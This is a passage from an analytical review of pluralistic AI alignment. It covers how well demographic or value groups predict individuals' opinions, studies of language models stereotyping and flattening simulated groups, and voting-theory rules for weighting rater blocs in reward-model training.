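| *Demographic Pluralism* | Statistical agencies set the categories, and a language model selects among them | No, because the groups consist of invented people | Only as one combination of attributes | Other groups take over that person's share |
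| Lin and Wei | Reddit users form the forums, and a language model describes them | People can join or leave a forum, but a language model writes its profile | Yes | Someone who uses no forum leaves no data |
| *Modular Pluralism* | The developer, by choosing the training texts | A user can request a perspective but cannot redraw the communities | Not when the system answers from one perspective | The closest available model stands in |
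| Zhao and colleagues | The survey's designers, or whoever supplies the sample answers | Yes, if the person supplies the answers | Yes, though the add-on adapts to one group at a time | The person's own answers can replace the group's |

Letting people belong to several groups is more realistic, but it makes counting harder. Suppose 60 of 100 people belong to one group, 50 belong to another and 10 belong to both. Adding the group sizes gives 110, because 10 people are counted twice. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the usual formula for combining groups by size fails when groups overlap. A designer who wants a national total therefore has a practical reason to put everyone in exactly one group.

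The four methods are research systems, and none of them determines what users of a commercial assistant receive. Developers of a commercial assistant would face the same choices, and the choices would matter more. A poor estimate of Belgian opinion misinforms its readers, but an assistant that sorted its users this way could give a Muslim graduate answers meant for someone else.

### Finer groups have less data

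The program in *Demographic Pluralism* puts everyone between 15 and 64 in one age band, which covers both schoolchildren and people about to retire. Narrower categories would separate them, but would leave fewer people in each group to learn from. For example, dividing a survey of 1,000 people by two genders, two age bands, three levels of education and five religions makes 60 groups, with an average of about 17 people in each. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the whole sample and about 24 points for a group of 17.

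Whether the finer figure is worth using depends on how much the cell really differs from everyone else. If 60 percent of the whole sample support a policy, a designer who uses that figure for every cell will be wrong about the cells that differ, but using each cell's own 17 answers will also produce errors because the sample is so small.

| Real support in the cell | Error from using the overall figure | Typical error from using 17 answers | Answers needed to break even |
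|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 15 points | 10.5 points | about 8 |
| 65 percent | 5 points | 11.6 points | about 91 |

The last column is p(1 − p)/d², where p is the real support in the cell and d is its distance from the overall figure. (This ignores the small error in the overall figure.) A group that differs sharply from the rest is worth separating even if it gave few answers, but one that differs slightly needs far more data. The designer does not know the real support, so they have to judge how large the differences are likely to be.

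Real cells also vary in size. A religion with 5 percent of the population has about 50 members in the survey, and dividing them by gender, age and education leaves about four people per cell. As groups get finer, the data becomes too sparse first for the small minorities that finer groups are supposed to help.

Partial pooling, a statistical method, partly solves this problem. It combines a cell's own figure with the overall one and gives the cell's figure more weight as its sample grows. Wu and Bodhwani recommend it for sparse groups as long as the assumptions are explicit. If overall support is 60 percent and support typically varies by about 10 points between cells, a cell with n answers gets a weight of n/(n + 24). Suppose 13 of the 17 people in a cell support the policy, or 76 percent. Their figure gets a weight of 0.41, so the pooled estimate is about 67 percent. This reduces the error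 on average, but it pulls the smallest cells hardest toward the overall figure, so a small minority with unusual views will look more like everyone else than it is.

A language model can also write opinions for a cell with no respondents, as it does in *Demographic Pluralism*. Those opinions come from associations in its training text, so the risk is stereotyping rather than sampling error. Wu and Bodhwani suggest testing such a model on questions where real groups give similar answers, to see whether it predicts large differences that don't exist.

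The smallest possible group is one person, but a system then needs that person's answers to many questions. Lin and Wei consider this too expensive and think there is too little data, so they propose communities as a middle ground. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest the shortage is less serious, since 12 answers were enough to beat a demographic description, at least at predicting answers to other survey questions on the same topic. An assistant with a long record of conversations may have far more data than that, so group information would be most useful for new users.

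### What developers' published rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their assistants should behave. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits that customisation, personalisation and localisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will not override any principle above the "guideline" level, the rank of instructions that are easiest to override, except where the law requires localisation. A user's country can therefore change an assistant's default behaviour but should not switch off a higher-ranking rule. The February 2025 rules, which the blogger thezvi listed by heading in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included upholding fairness and not helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views". In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic asks its assistant to help the individuals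 it works with and to treat them as adults who can decide what is good for them. It distinguishes between these individuals by role, as operators, who build products on the model, or users. That is closer to tailoring for a person than for a value bloc. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI adds that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and to be able to question it. Users could hardly do that if a system had put them in a group without telling them.

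## How much group membership says about a person's values

An assistant that secretly sorted its users into groups would be easier to defend if group membership predicted what those users value. Researchers have measured how well it does, and most of the results resemble the example of the 100 people. In that example, 75 percent of bloc A and 45 percent of bloc B want answer X. That 30-point gap is large for an opinion survey, but knowing everyone's bloc adds only four correct guesses in 100.

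### Wide gaps and weak predictions

A gap between the averages of two blocs may not hold between individual members. If one member is picked at random from each bloc, there is a 41 percent chance (0.75 × 0.55) that the member of A wants X and the member of B wants Y, as the averages would suggest. There is a 48 percent chance that both want the same answer, and an 11 percent chance that the member of A wants Y and the member of B wants X.

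Some gaps between blocs do not improve guesses about what their members want. If 22 of bloc B's 40 members wanted X, rather than 18, the blocs would still be 20 points apart, but most members of both would want X, so X would be the best guess for everyone.

A more sensitive measure is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them. If X counts as 1 and Y as 0, the variance of all 100 answers is 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.233. The variance of the bloc averages around the overall average is 0.60 × 0.12² + 0.40 × 0.18², or 0.022. The blocs therefore account for about 9 percent of the variation, and the other 91 percent is disagreement among members of the same bloc.

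Real groups can be about that informative, or much less so. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculated the same share for Americans who answered the General Social Survey, a long-running study of public attitudes. Political views accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but only about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks.

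Averages are much more useful for forecasting a total. In a far larger bloc with the same split as A, a random sample of a thousand members would very probably include between 720 and 780 who want X, though nobody could say which ones.

### How much a system can learn from a label

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared how well a language model could predict a person's ratings of items from different descriptions of that person. The description could be a list of demographic details, a sample of the person's ratings of other items, or a value profile, which is a short, plain account of the values that seem to explain those sample ratings, written by another language model.

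Sorensen and colleagues scored each kind of description by its usable information, meaning how much it reduces the model's prediction error. If the model gave probability p to the answer a person chose, the error is −log p, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. They trained one version of the model with the description and one without it, then compared their average errors on people who were in neither version's training data.

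The two blocs illustrate the calculation. A model given no information about individuals assigns X a probability of 0.63, and its average logarithmic error is 0.951 bits. A model given each person's bloc assigns X a probability of 0.75 for members of A and 0.45 for members of B, which lowers the average error to 0.884 bits. The labels therefore hold 0.067 bits of usable information, about 7 percent of what a perfect description of each person would hold. The amount of usable information depends on the model. A postcode may reveal a lot about someone's income, but it holds no usable information for a model that hasn't learned how the two are related.

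| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | Ratings | Did demographics help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion questions | 10,000 | 731,000 | Yes |
| Hate speech | Whether posts are hateful | 864 | 37,000 | Little |
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 | Little |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgments | 4,500 | 199,000 | Has no demographics |
| Habermas | UK opinion questions | 259 | 3,100 | Little, with noisy results |
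| PRISM | Chatbot replies | 1,400 | 8,000 | Little, with noisy results |

A person's own ratings were the most informative description, followed by value profiles and then demographics. On the four datasets with more than 30,000 ratings, the profiles kept over 70 percent of the usable information in the ratings they summarised. Demographics held more information than the profiles only on OpinionQA, and Sorensen and colleagues attributed this to political affiliation. Giving the model both profiles and demographics usually worked best, so demographics added information that the profiles had missed.

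Two details of the data weaken these results somewhat. Each "rater" in ValuePrism is a value, right or duty rather than a person, so the 70 percent figure rests on three large datasets of human judgments, not four. Demographics may also have looked uninformative in DICES partly because the model had too few people to learn from. A model must see many different people to learn what demographics imply, and after half of the raters in each dataset were reserved for testing, about 80 remained in DICES, compared with about 5,000 in OpinionQA.

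A later study avoids this problem and still finds that demographics add little once a system knows some of a person's opinions. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, used answers from 1,000 American respondents to a Pew Research Center survey on economic inequality and 1,513 respondents to an international survey on national identity. Eleven language models were given eight of each person's answers and predicted others. Adding 15 demographic details reduced the median model's error by 3 percent in the first survey and 1 percent in the second. A conventional statistical model fitted to real people's answers improved slightly less, so the small improvement is not due to a weakness specific to language models. Demographics ought to help predict answers to political questions like these, but eight answers about inequality probably already reveal much of a person's politics.

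*ExpertIVS* (2026) reports a similar result for 12 countries, using written accounts of each person's values. Leaving out demographics lowered accuracy only from 90.78 to 90.54 percent. In a harder test of generalisation, leaving them out lowered accuracy from 57.4 to 54.8 percent, so demographics helped more when the written account was less directly relevant. Predicting demographics from values worked poorly. In India, for example, a model identified people's level of education correctly only 7.5 percent of the time.

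### Clusters made from value profiles

A designer can group people by their values instead of their demographics. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters by the value profile that best predicted their ratings. They started with 100 candidate profiles, searched for the set of two, four or eight that gave the smallest prediction error, and assigned each rater to the best match, so that everyone in a cluster shared one profile.

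Two clusters kept 60 percent of the usable information on DICES and 51 percent on OpinionQA. Eight clusters did roughly as well on both datasets as giving every rater a separate profile. Clustering kept less information about hate speech and moral judgments, though still at least 20 percent. Either people's views on those subjects do not fall into a few types, or the method failed to find them.

The clusters also did better than the most informative single demographic attribute in each of the three large datasets that record demographics. Two clusters beat country on DICES, and four beat religiosity on the hate speech dataset and ideology on OpinionQA. On OpinionQA the clusters largely matched ideology, since one was mostly self-described liberals and another almost entirely conservatives. On DICES they cut across every demographic group and divided people by how easily language offended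 them, which censuses don't record.

This is good evidence that opinion clusters can predict better than conventional groups, but it supports using groups less than it appears to. The method needs some of a person's own ratings to assign them to a cluster, and a system that has those ratings could use them directly, with more information than the cluster provides. Clusters may still be worth having for other reasons. Sorensen and colleagues mention protecting privacy, since a shared profile exposes less about any one person, and avoiding the risk of tailoring a system too closely to its user.

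They also make a moral argument for describing people by their values. People don't choose the country or economic circumstances they are born into, but they can reflect on their values and change them, so it may be fairer to represent them by values they endorse. Kymlicka used the same distinction between choice and circumstance to defend special rights for cultural groups. Here the distinction favours letting people edit their own profiles, since an inferred profile is only a guess and several sets of values could explain the same ratings.

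### When a model answers for the group

Many assistants will have a user's demographic details before they have any of the user's opinions. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models use such details. It drew on 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. Each model answered 55 of the survey's questions on each respondent's behalf, given either no information about the person, a demographic profile, or a conversation. Accuracy was the correlation between the model's answers and the person's real ones.

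They also calculated a homogenization rate, the share of people whom a model moves closer to their group's median answers. Suppose a group's median answers to two questions are 3 and 3, and one member answered 1 and 4. That member's distance from the medians is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. If the model answers 3 and 2 for that person, its distance is 1, so the person counts as homogenized.

If one person's answers are replaced with those of another person drawn at random from the same group, they move closer to the group's middle about half the time, because either person is equally likely to be nearer the middle. Zhong and colleagues checked this on the survey data and got about 50 percent, with a range of 45 to 55. Only a rate above that range is a sign that a model is pulling people towards the group.

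| Model | Accuracy with no information | Accuracy with a profile | Accuracy with a conversation | Homogenization rate with a profile | Homogenization rate with a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
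| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |

Demographic profiles improved accuracy in five of the seven models, and those five all had homogenization rates above 55 percent. To check that the groups themselves caused the homogenization, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate. In the same five models, the real labels produced significantly higher rates than the shuffled ones for all six demographic attributes. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate with a profile even though its homogenization rate was 69 percent, so moving predictions towards the group does not always improve accuracy, even on average.

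A high rate can still be reasonable. If a system knows only someone's group, its best guess is usually close to the middle of that group, and a system that always gave the median answers would have a rate of nearly 100 percent. Guessing X for everyone in bloc A is sensible for the same reason, though it is wrong about 15 people. The mistake is to call such guesses personalisation. A low rate doesn't guarantee that a system is responding to the individual, either. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate but also the lowest accuracy with a profile, so its answers were probably just erratic.

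Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 play each respondent in one discussion of careers and another of investments, which produced 2,000 dialogues. When models were given a dialogue instead of a profile, the homogenization rate fell in every model, and the average dropped from 66 to 44 percent. But accuracy also fell in most models, and in four of the seven it was lower than when the model had no information about the person. The dialogues made the answers less typical of the group but not reliably closer to the person's own. This may be because talk about investments reveals little about someone's religious or moral views, whereas ratings and survey answers are much closer to what a model has to predict.

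In a check on 80 real conversations, three of four models gave answers further from the middle of the group than they had with profiles. This supports the claim that homogenization fell, but not that accuracy improved, because the check measured only distance from the group.

### Flattening in the models of 2023 and since

Concern about models flattening groups predates these experiments. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people. They compared what members of 16 identity groups wrote about themselves and about political questions with what four models from 2023, including GPT-4, wrote when told to speak as a member of one of those groups. Other participants imitated groups they did not belong to.

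On many questions, the models answered more like people imitating a group than like its members, particularly when they spoke as non-binary people or people with impaired vision. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Online text rarely identifies its author, and text that mentions a group is often written by outsiders, so a model learns how outsiders describe the group. The models' replies also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 replies, the two GPT models tended to cover only three of five possible positions. The researchers attributed this lack of variety to training that rewards the most likely text, and predicted that newer models trained in the same way would have the same faults.

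Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that five newer models wrote more stereotyped and less varied self-descriptions when portraying non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people than when portraying others. Larger models did no better than small ones. The models relied less on stereotypes when given a name such as "Ms. Garcia", or an interview in which the person stated their background, than when given an explicit group label.

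Chen and colleagues gave four models only a person's demographic details and compared the simulated answers with real ones. Political views account for about 10 percent of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but they accounted for 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. Some exaggeration is inevitable when a model must give one answer per person. If it answers X for everyone in bloc A and Y for everyone in bloc B, the blocs account for 100 percent of the variation, even if their real share is 9 percent. But the exaggeration remained when the models could give a probability for each answer, so the one-answer format does not fully explain it.

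No model in that study predicted individuals' answers better than a table listing the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On World Values Survey questions, the table was right 39 percent of the time, and models that had to pick one answer were right 17 to 25 percent of the time. A designer who wants to use demographics would do better to count real people's answers than to rely on these models' predictions.

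Wang, Shan and Ku found the opposite error, with differences between groups coming out too small. Given a person's demographics and eight of their answers, the median model produced gaps about a fifth of their real size. White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to reject reducing economic inequality as a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), which simulated the populations of different countries, found both errors, depending on how the researchers constructed the simulated people. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the disagreement between the American studies too.

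Wang, Shan and Ku also tested whether models' predictions depend more on a person's demographic profile or on their own answers. They combined one respondent's answers with another's profile, and the predictions mostly followed the profile. The models predicted that people described as earning $100,000 or more were 51 points more likely to own stocks and similar investments than people described as earning $30,000 to $50,000. When the researchers regrouped the same predictions by the actual incomes of the people who gave the answers, the gap was 2 points, compared with a real gap of 45.

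### Politics, religion and country

Language models may use group labels badly even when the labels are informative. In the Pew survey, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income. Seven of the eleven language models reversed the direction of this difference. A statistical model fitted to real answers reproduced 77 percent of the real differences between groups' attitudes, compared with 22 percent for the median language model. Religion and race therefore carry information about political attitudes, but a designer who relied on a language model for that information would lose most of it.

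Models do better on some averages. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found that models largely preserved the order of age and education groups on two outcomes, with correlations generally above 0.98 between real and simulated averages. But correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between groups, and it would be perfect even if every gap were a fifth of its real size.

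Together, country and social background can also explain a good deal. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each of ten commercial models, they scored from 0 to 1 how closely the model's answers to questions on values and opinions matched each person's. They tried to predict these scores from a person's country and from 15 social factors, including education, income and religion.

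Country alone explained 7 to 28 percent of the variation in agreement with the models, depending on the model, at least as much as all 15 social factors together. Country and social factors combined explained 28 to 43 percent. Differences between countries hardly changed when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social make-up, so factors such as wealth and education explain little of them. Of the social factors, religious denomination produced the widest gap, and Muslims agreed with the models least.

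These percentages are much higher than the 9 percent for the two blocs, but they concern how much people agree with a model, averaged over dozens of questions. Averaging removes much of the randomness in single answers, and two people can agree with a model equally often while disagreeing with each other. Country also explained far less for most of the models on 21 questions about basic values, such as how much a person cares about tradition or security. Even the best combination left more than half of the variation unexplained.

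The strongest practical reason to pay attention to groups is that the choice of who rates a model's replies in training can affect how it behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black raters scored them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than White raters did. The researchers then trained versions of seven models on different groups' ratings. Training on women's ratings produced replies that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than training on men's, and training on liberals' ratings produced replies that scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than training on conservatives'. Another language model scored these replies, so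 the results are better evidence of a difference in behavior than of which version is preferable.

Members of the same group still disagreed widely. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. How training handled this disagreement affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, while using only the majority's view lowered it by 0.158. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between the versions trained on women's and men's ratings.

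Groups that predict individuals' values poorly can still change a model's behaviour, because training adds up many judgments and small average differences affect the total. A reward model fitted only to bloc A would score X above Y by 1.10, the logarithm of 45/15. One fitted only to bloc B would score X below Y by 0.20, the logarithm of 22/18. A developer who recruited raters only from bloc B would therefore get an assistant that leans towards Y, although most of the 100 people want X.

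## How results change when blocs vote instead of people

The developer can avoid that tilt by recruiting raters from both blocs and asking everyone for the same number of comparisons. Training then gives each person equal weight, and the results are a baseline for judging rules under which blocs vote.

### What training favours when it counts individuals

If people compare only two answers, the one that more of them prefer gets the higher score. With three or more answers, the winner is less obvious. Halpern and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the developer knows exactly how many people prefer each answer to each of the others, and the reward model can give any answer any score. Training then ranks the answers by their Borda scores, where an answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer chosen at random.

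Any set of scores implies an average win rate for each answer against its rivals. If an answer's actual win rate is higher than the implied one, raising its score improves the fit, and if it is lower, lowering the score does. At the best fit, the two rates are therefore equal for every answer. Since a higher score always implies a higher win rate, the best-fit scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

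Suppose the 100 people from the earlier example get a third option, Z. If X is a reply to the grieving user that draws on faith and Y is a secular one, Z might offer sympathy and ask what kind of comfort would help. The 100 people rank the replies like this:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | X | Z | Y |
| 12 | Z | X | Y |
| 20 | Z | Y | X |
| 17 | Y | Z | X |

As before, 63 people prefer X to Y. X also beats Z by 51 to 49, so its average support is 57 percent. Z loses to X but beats Y by 83 to 17, so it averages 66 percent. Y averages 27 percent. Training therefore gives Z the highest score, although 51 people like X best.

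Z wins because nobody puts it last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable answers over those backed by a narrower majority. That seems reasonable for a default that people with conflicting views must share, but critics of the rule have long objected that it helps bland options beat distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. If the developer replaces each split with the majority's label before training, the ranking instead depends on how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. X wins two, Z wins one and Y wins none, so X comes first.

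The result also depends on which rival answers are in the pool. Language models often write many versions of the same reply, and each version counts as a rival. In this example, X would overtake Z if versions of Y made up less than about 5 percent of the pool, because Z's lead comes from its easy wins over Y. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, though someone has to define resemblance. Real reward models also fall short of the ideal case because they use the same parameters to score every answer, which sometimes makes them score an answer below one that every rater liked less.

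None of these results depends on who belongs to which bloc. If ten people moved from bloc A to bloc B and kept their opinions, every score would stay the same.

### How 33 people can outvote 67

Suppose that 100 people belong to five blocs of 20, and each bloc casts one vote for whatever most of its members want. If 11 people in each of three blocs support a proposal and nobody in the other two does, it wins by three blocs to two with 33 supporters out of 100. Weighting the blocs by size would not change the result, because they are all the same size.

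The same number of supporters can produce quite different results if they are spread differently over the blocs:

| Supporters in each bloc | Blocs won | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 11, 11, 0, 0 | 3 | Passes |
| 20, 13, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | Fails |
| 7, 7, 7, 6, 6 | 0 | Fails |

With more and larger blocs, an even smaller minority can win. If there are 101 blocs of 101 people, a proposal needs 51 supporters in each of 51 blocs, which is 2,601 people out of 10,201, or 25.5 percent. The minimum share approaches a quarter as the blocs grow in number and size.

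As in the two-bloc example, the problem comes from recording only one view for each bloc. A developer makes the same mistake by taking the majority label within each group of raters and then the majority across groups.

Voting by bloc gives the same result as counting individuals when everybody is in one bloc, and also when 100 people form 100 blocs of one. Only the arrangements in between can give a different result, so making the blocs smaller does not steadily bring the result closer to the individual count.

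### How much weight a bloc should have

In 1946, Lionel Penrose argued that weighting blocs' votes by number of members gives large blocs too much power, although it seems fairer than giving blocs of different sizes one vote each.

*On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) restates Penrose's assumptions that there are two options and that everyone is equally likely to choose either one, independently of everyone else. One person's vote then changes the outcome only if the rest of their bloc is evenly split and the bloc's vote is decisive. The chance of an even split in a bloc of n people is about √(2/(πn)), which is 8 percent for 100 people and 0.8 percent for 10,000. For everyone to have equal influence, a bloc's voting power should therefore grow with the square root of its size. The larger bloc in this example needs ten times the voting power of the smaller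 one, although it has 100 times as many members.

Here, a bloc's power means the chance that its vote decides the outcome, not the weight of its vote. If three blocs have weights of 3, 2 and 2 and a majority wins, any two of them can outvote the third, so all three have equal power.

*On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) looks for the voting weights that best satisfy people's preferences overall, rather than those that give everyone equal influence. In one example, two blocs have one person each and a third has three, and each person is equally likely to want either of two options. If each bloc's vote is weighted by its size, the bloc of three always decides, and the minority of people gets its way in six of the 32 possible patterns of opinion. With one vote per bloc, this happens in only two patterns, so equal weights work better here than weights proportional to size.

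Their general rule is to weight a bloc's vote by its surplus, meaning the number of members who can be expected to agree with the vote minus the number who can be expected to disagree. If 62 percent of a bloc favour a proposal and 38 percent oppose it, the surplus is 24 percent of the membership. In the two-bloc example, A votes for X with a surplus of 45 − 15, or 30 people, and B votes for Y with a surplus of 22 − 18, or 4. X wins by 26, the same lead it has when people vote individually, 63 to 37. The rule also corrects the result in the five-bloc example. Three blocs support the proposal with a surplus of 2 each, and two oppose it with a surplus of 20 each, so it loses by 34.

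A designer who knew the surplus on every question could just count the people. Weights are useful when the designer has to fix them in advance, using the average surplus over many questions. That average depends on how members' opinions are related. Barberà and Jackson suppose that each bloc consists of sub-blocs, such as farmers or union members, whose members always agree with one another but decide independently of the other sub-blocs.

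| | Bloc of 10,000 | Bloc of 40,000 | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of sub-blocs | 100 sub-blocs of 100 people | 100 sub-blocs of 400 people | 1 to 4 |
| Same size of sub-bloc | 100 sub-blocs of 100 people | 400 sub-blocs of 100 people | 1 to 2 |

When sub-blocs decide independently, their votes behave like coin tosses. On average, one side leads the other by about 8 in 100 tosses and by about 16 in 400. Suppose one bloc has 10,000 people and another has 40,000. If each has 100 sub-blocs, the average surplus is about 8 × 100, or 800 people, in the smaller bloc and 8 × 400, or 3,200, in the larger, so weight should be proportional to size. If every sub-bloc has 100 people, the larger bloc has 400 sub-blocs and its average surplus is only about 16 × 100, or 1,600, so weight should be proportional to the square root of size.

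The right weight therefore depends on how united a bloc is. If the 10,000 people in the smaller bloc all agreed on everything, their surplus would always be 10,000, and their bloc's vote should carry about six times the weight of the vote of the larger bloc, whose 40,000 people are split into 400 sub-blocs. This rule is efficient, but it gives bloc leaders a reason to exaggerate how united their members are.

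European governments have disagreed over this choice of weights. The Nice Treaty of 2000 gave large countries less than proportional weight in the Council of Ministers, while a draft constitution in 2003 made weight proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson found that weights very close to the Nice ones would be justified if every country were made up of sub-blocs of one million people, and the draft constitution's weights would be justified if every country had the same number of sub-blocs. They suspected that the real situation was between these two cases, since even Malta and Luxembourg probably have more than one sub-bloc but fewer than Germany.

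The square-root rule is fragile because it assumes that voters decide independently, as Kirsch and Langner (2012) point out in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*. Suppose the opinions of any two people in the same bloc have a correlation of 0.01. The typical surplus in a bloc of 10,000 is then about 71 times that in a bloc of 100, compared with 10 times if everyone decides independently. For blocs of millions, even a slight tendency to agree makes the right weight almost proportional to size, provided all the blocs are equally united.

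Kurz and colleagues reached much the same conclusion for decisions on a scale, such as a tax rate or how cautious an assistant should be. They assumed that each bloc's representative takes the position of its middle member, and that the blocs adopt the middle position after weighting. If opinions are independent, the middle member of a large bloc is usually near the centre of the whole population, so large blocs often get their way and need only weights proportional to the square root of their size. If opinions instead differ from bloc to bloc, large blocs lose this advantage and need weights proportional to their size.

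A bloc's weight should also depend on how well its representative reflects its members. In Barberà and Jackson's example, a large country whose dictator ignores public opinion when voting should have less weight than a smaller country with a responsive government. The same applies when a language model predicts what a group wants. If the model identifies the majority's view correctly with probability q, and its mistakes don't depend on the majority's size, the bloc's weight should be multiplied by 2q − 1. A model that is right 70 percent of the time would leave the bloc with 40 percent of its usual weight, and one that is right half the time would leave it with none. Groups whose views models predict poorly would therefore lose influence through no fault of their own, so it would be better to ask their members.

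Even the best weights in this sense can leave some people with no influence. Barberà and Jackson consider two blocs of one sub-bloc each and a third that grows from five sub-blocs to seven. With five sub-blocs, the third bloc has 1.875 times the weight of each small bloc, so any two blocs can outvote the other. With seven, it has 2.186 times the weight, so it wins every vote, even when both small blocs oppose it.

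### Gaining by splitting or merging

Weights give people and designers a reason to change the blocs. Under one vote per bloc, a group gains by splitting, as bloc A did earlier when its two halves both voted for X. Square-root weights reduce this gain but do not remove it, since one bloc of 40 has a weight of √40, or about 6.3, while two blocs of 20 have a combined weight of about 8.9. If weights are proportional to size, splitting a bloc does not change its total weight, but the new boundary can still change which opinion has a majority on either side.

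Groups may also lose by merging when they bargain instead of voting. Suppose three people have to agree on how to divide a prize, and nobody gets anything unless all three accept. If they are equally strong bargainers, each gets a third. But if two of them bargain as one party, each of the two remaining parties gets half, so the partners get only a quarter each. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox after John Harsanyi, who described it in 1977.

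Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, repeats an explanation of the paradox by the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues. Two people who bargain separately have two "rights to talk", and they give up one when they merge, which helps the outsider. Vidal-Puga proposes letting each party make proposals in proportion to its number of members. In one example, each partner gets 1.14 when bargaining alone, 1.13 when the pair counts as one party, and 1.17 when the pair keeps both partners' chances to propose. A version of the paper published in 2012 reports that the paradox disappears under this rule in all "convex" games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

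Merging isn't always a mistake, even without that remedy. In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues found that it can benefit those who merge in situations other than pure bargaining (bargaining in which nothing happens unless everyone agrees). For instance, if any two of the three people could claim the prize without the third, two who formed a firm alliance would be in a strong position.

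The terms of the alliance also affect what its members get. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example in which three people bargain over money. Two of them value each extra dollar less than the one before, and the other does not. The two get half the money between them if they bargain separately, but one third if one player represents both. They can get two thirds if they sign a contract for sharing their winnings that makes one of them a tougher negotiator.

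This would matter if delegates for several value blocs had to agree on a model's rules. A designer who gave Japan and India a single delegate, as *Modular Pluralism* gave them a single model, could halve their influence without anyone in either country changing their mind. The number of clusters a developer tells an algorithm to find has the same effect, since it sets the number of parties.

When people vote as individuals, though, they can gain by forming a bloc. If 60 out of 100 people promise to vote together for whatever most of them want, 31 of them can decide every question. In a simple model, the statistician Gelman found that a bloc benefits its members most when its size is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 14 people out of 100. Outsiders can respond by forming blocs of their own, and Gelman expects blocs to keep forming and breaking up even if nobody's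 preferences change.

### Max-min training protects the worst-off bloc

Under all the weights discussed so far, a majority of the total weight wins, so a small bloc with unusual views may lose every time. Egalitarian rules put more emphasis on whoever does worst. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that is worth 2 to everyone with one that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but an egalitarian prefers the first because nobody gets less than 2.

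*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to groups of raters. It first proves an "impossibility result" about training with a single reward model. When groups disagree, the model learns an average of their preferences weighted by how much data each group supplies. The resulting assistant falls short of the best possible one for a given group by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of the other groups. For equally distinctive groups, this minimum shortfall is more than twice as large for a group with 10 percent of the data as for one with 60 percent (0.9ε versus 0.4ε). The minimum shortfall also grows as the developer weakens the penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour.

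The theorem is a good reason not to assume that one reward model serves everybody, but it does not show that training a single assistant another way would serve everybody. If two groups want opposite answers, an assistant that treats them alike cannot be the best possible one for both.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose to train the assistant, π, to maximise

min over groups u of R_u(π) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

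where R_u(π) is the average score that group u's own reward model gives the assistant's answers. The second term is the usual penalty, in which KL measures how far the assistant has moved from its earlier behaviour, π_ref, and β sets how much that costs. Ordinary training replaces the minimum with something close to an average weighted by the groups' shares of the data. Those shares do not appear in the max-min formula, so a group keeps the same protection however small it is. That is what averaging cannot offer.

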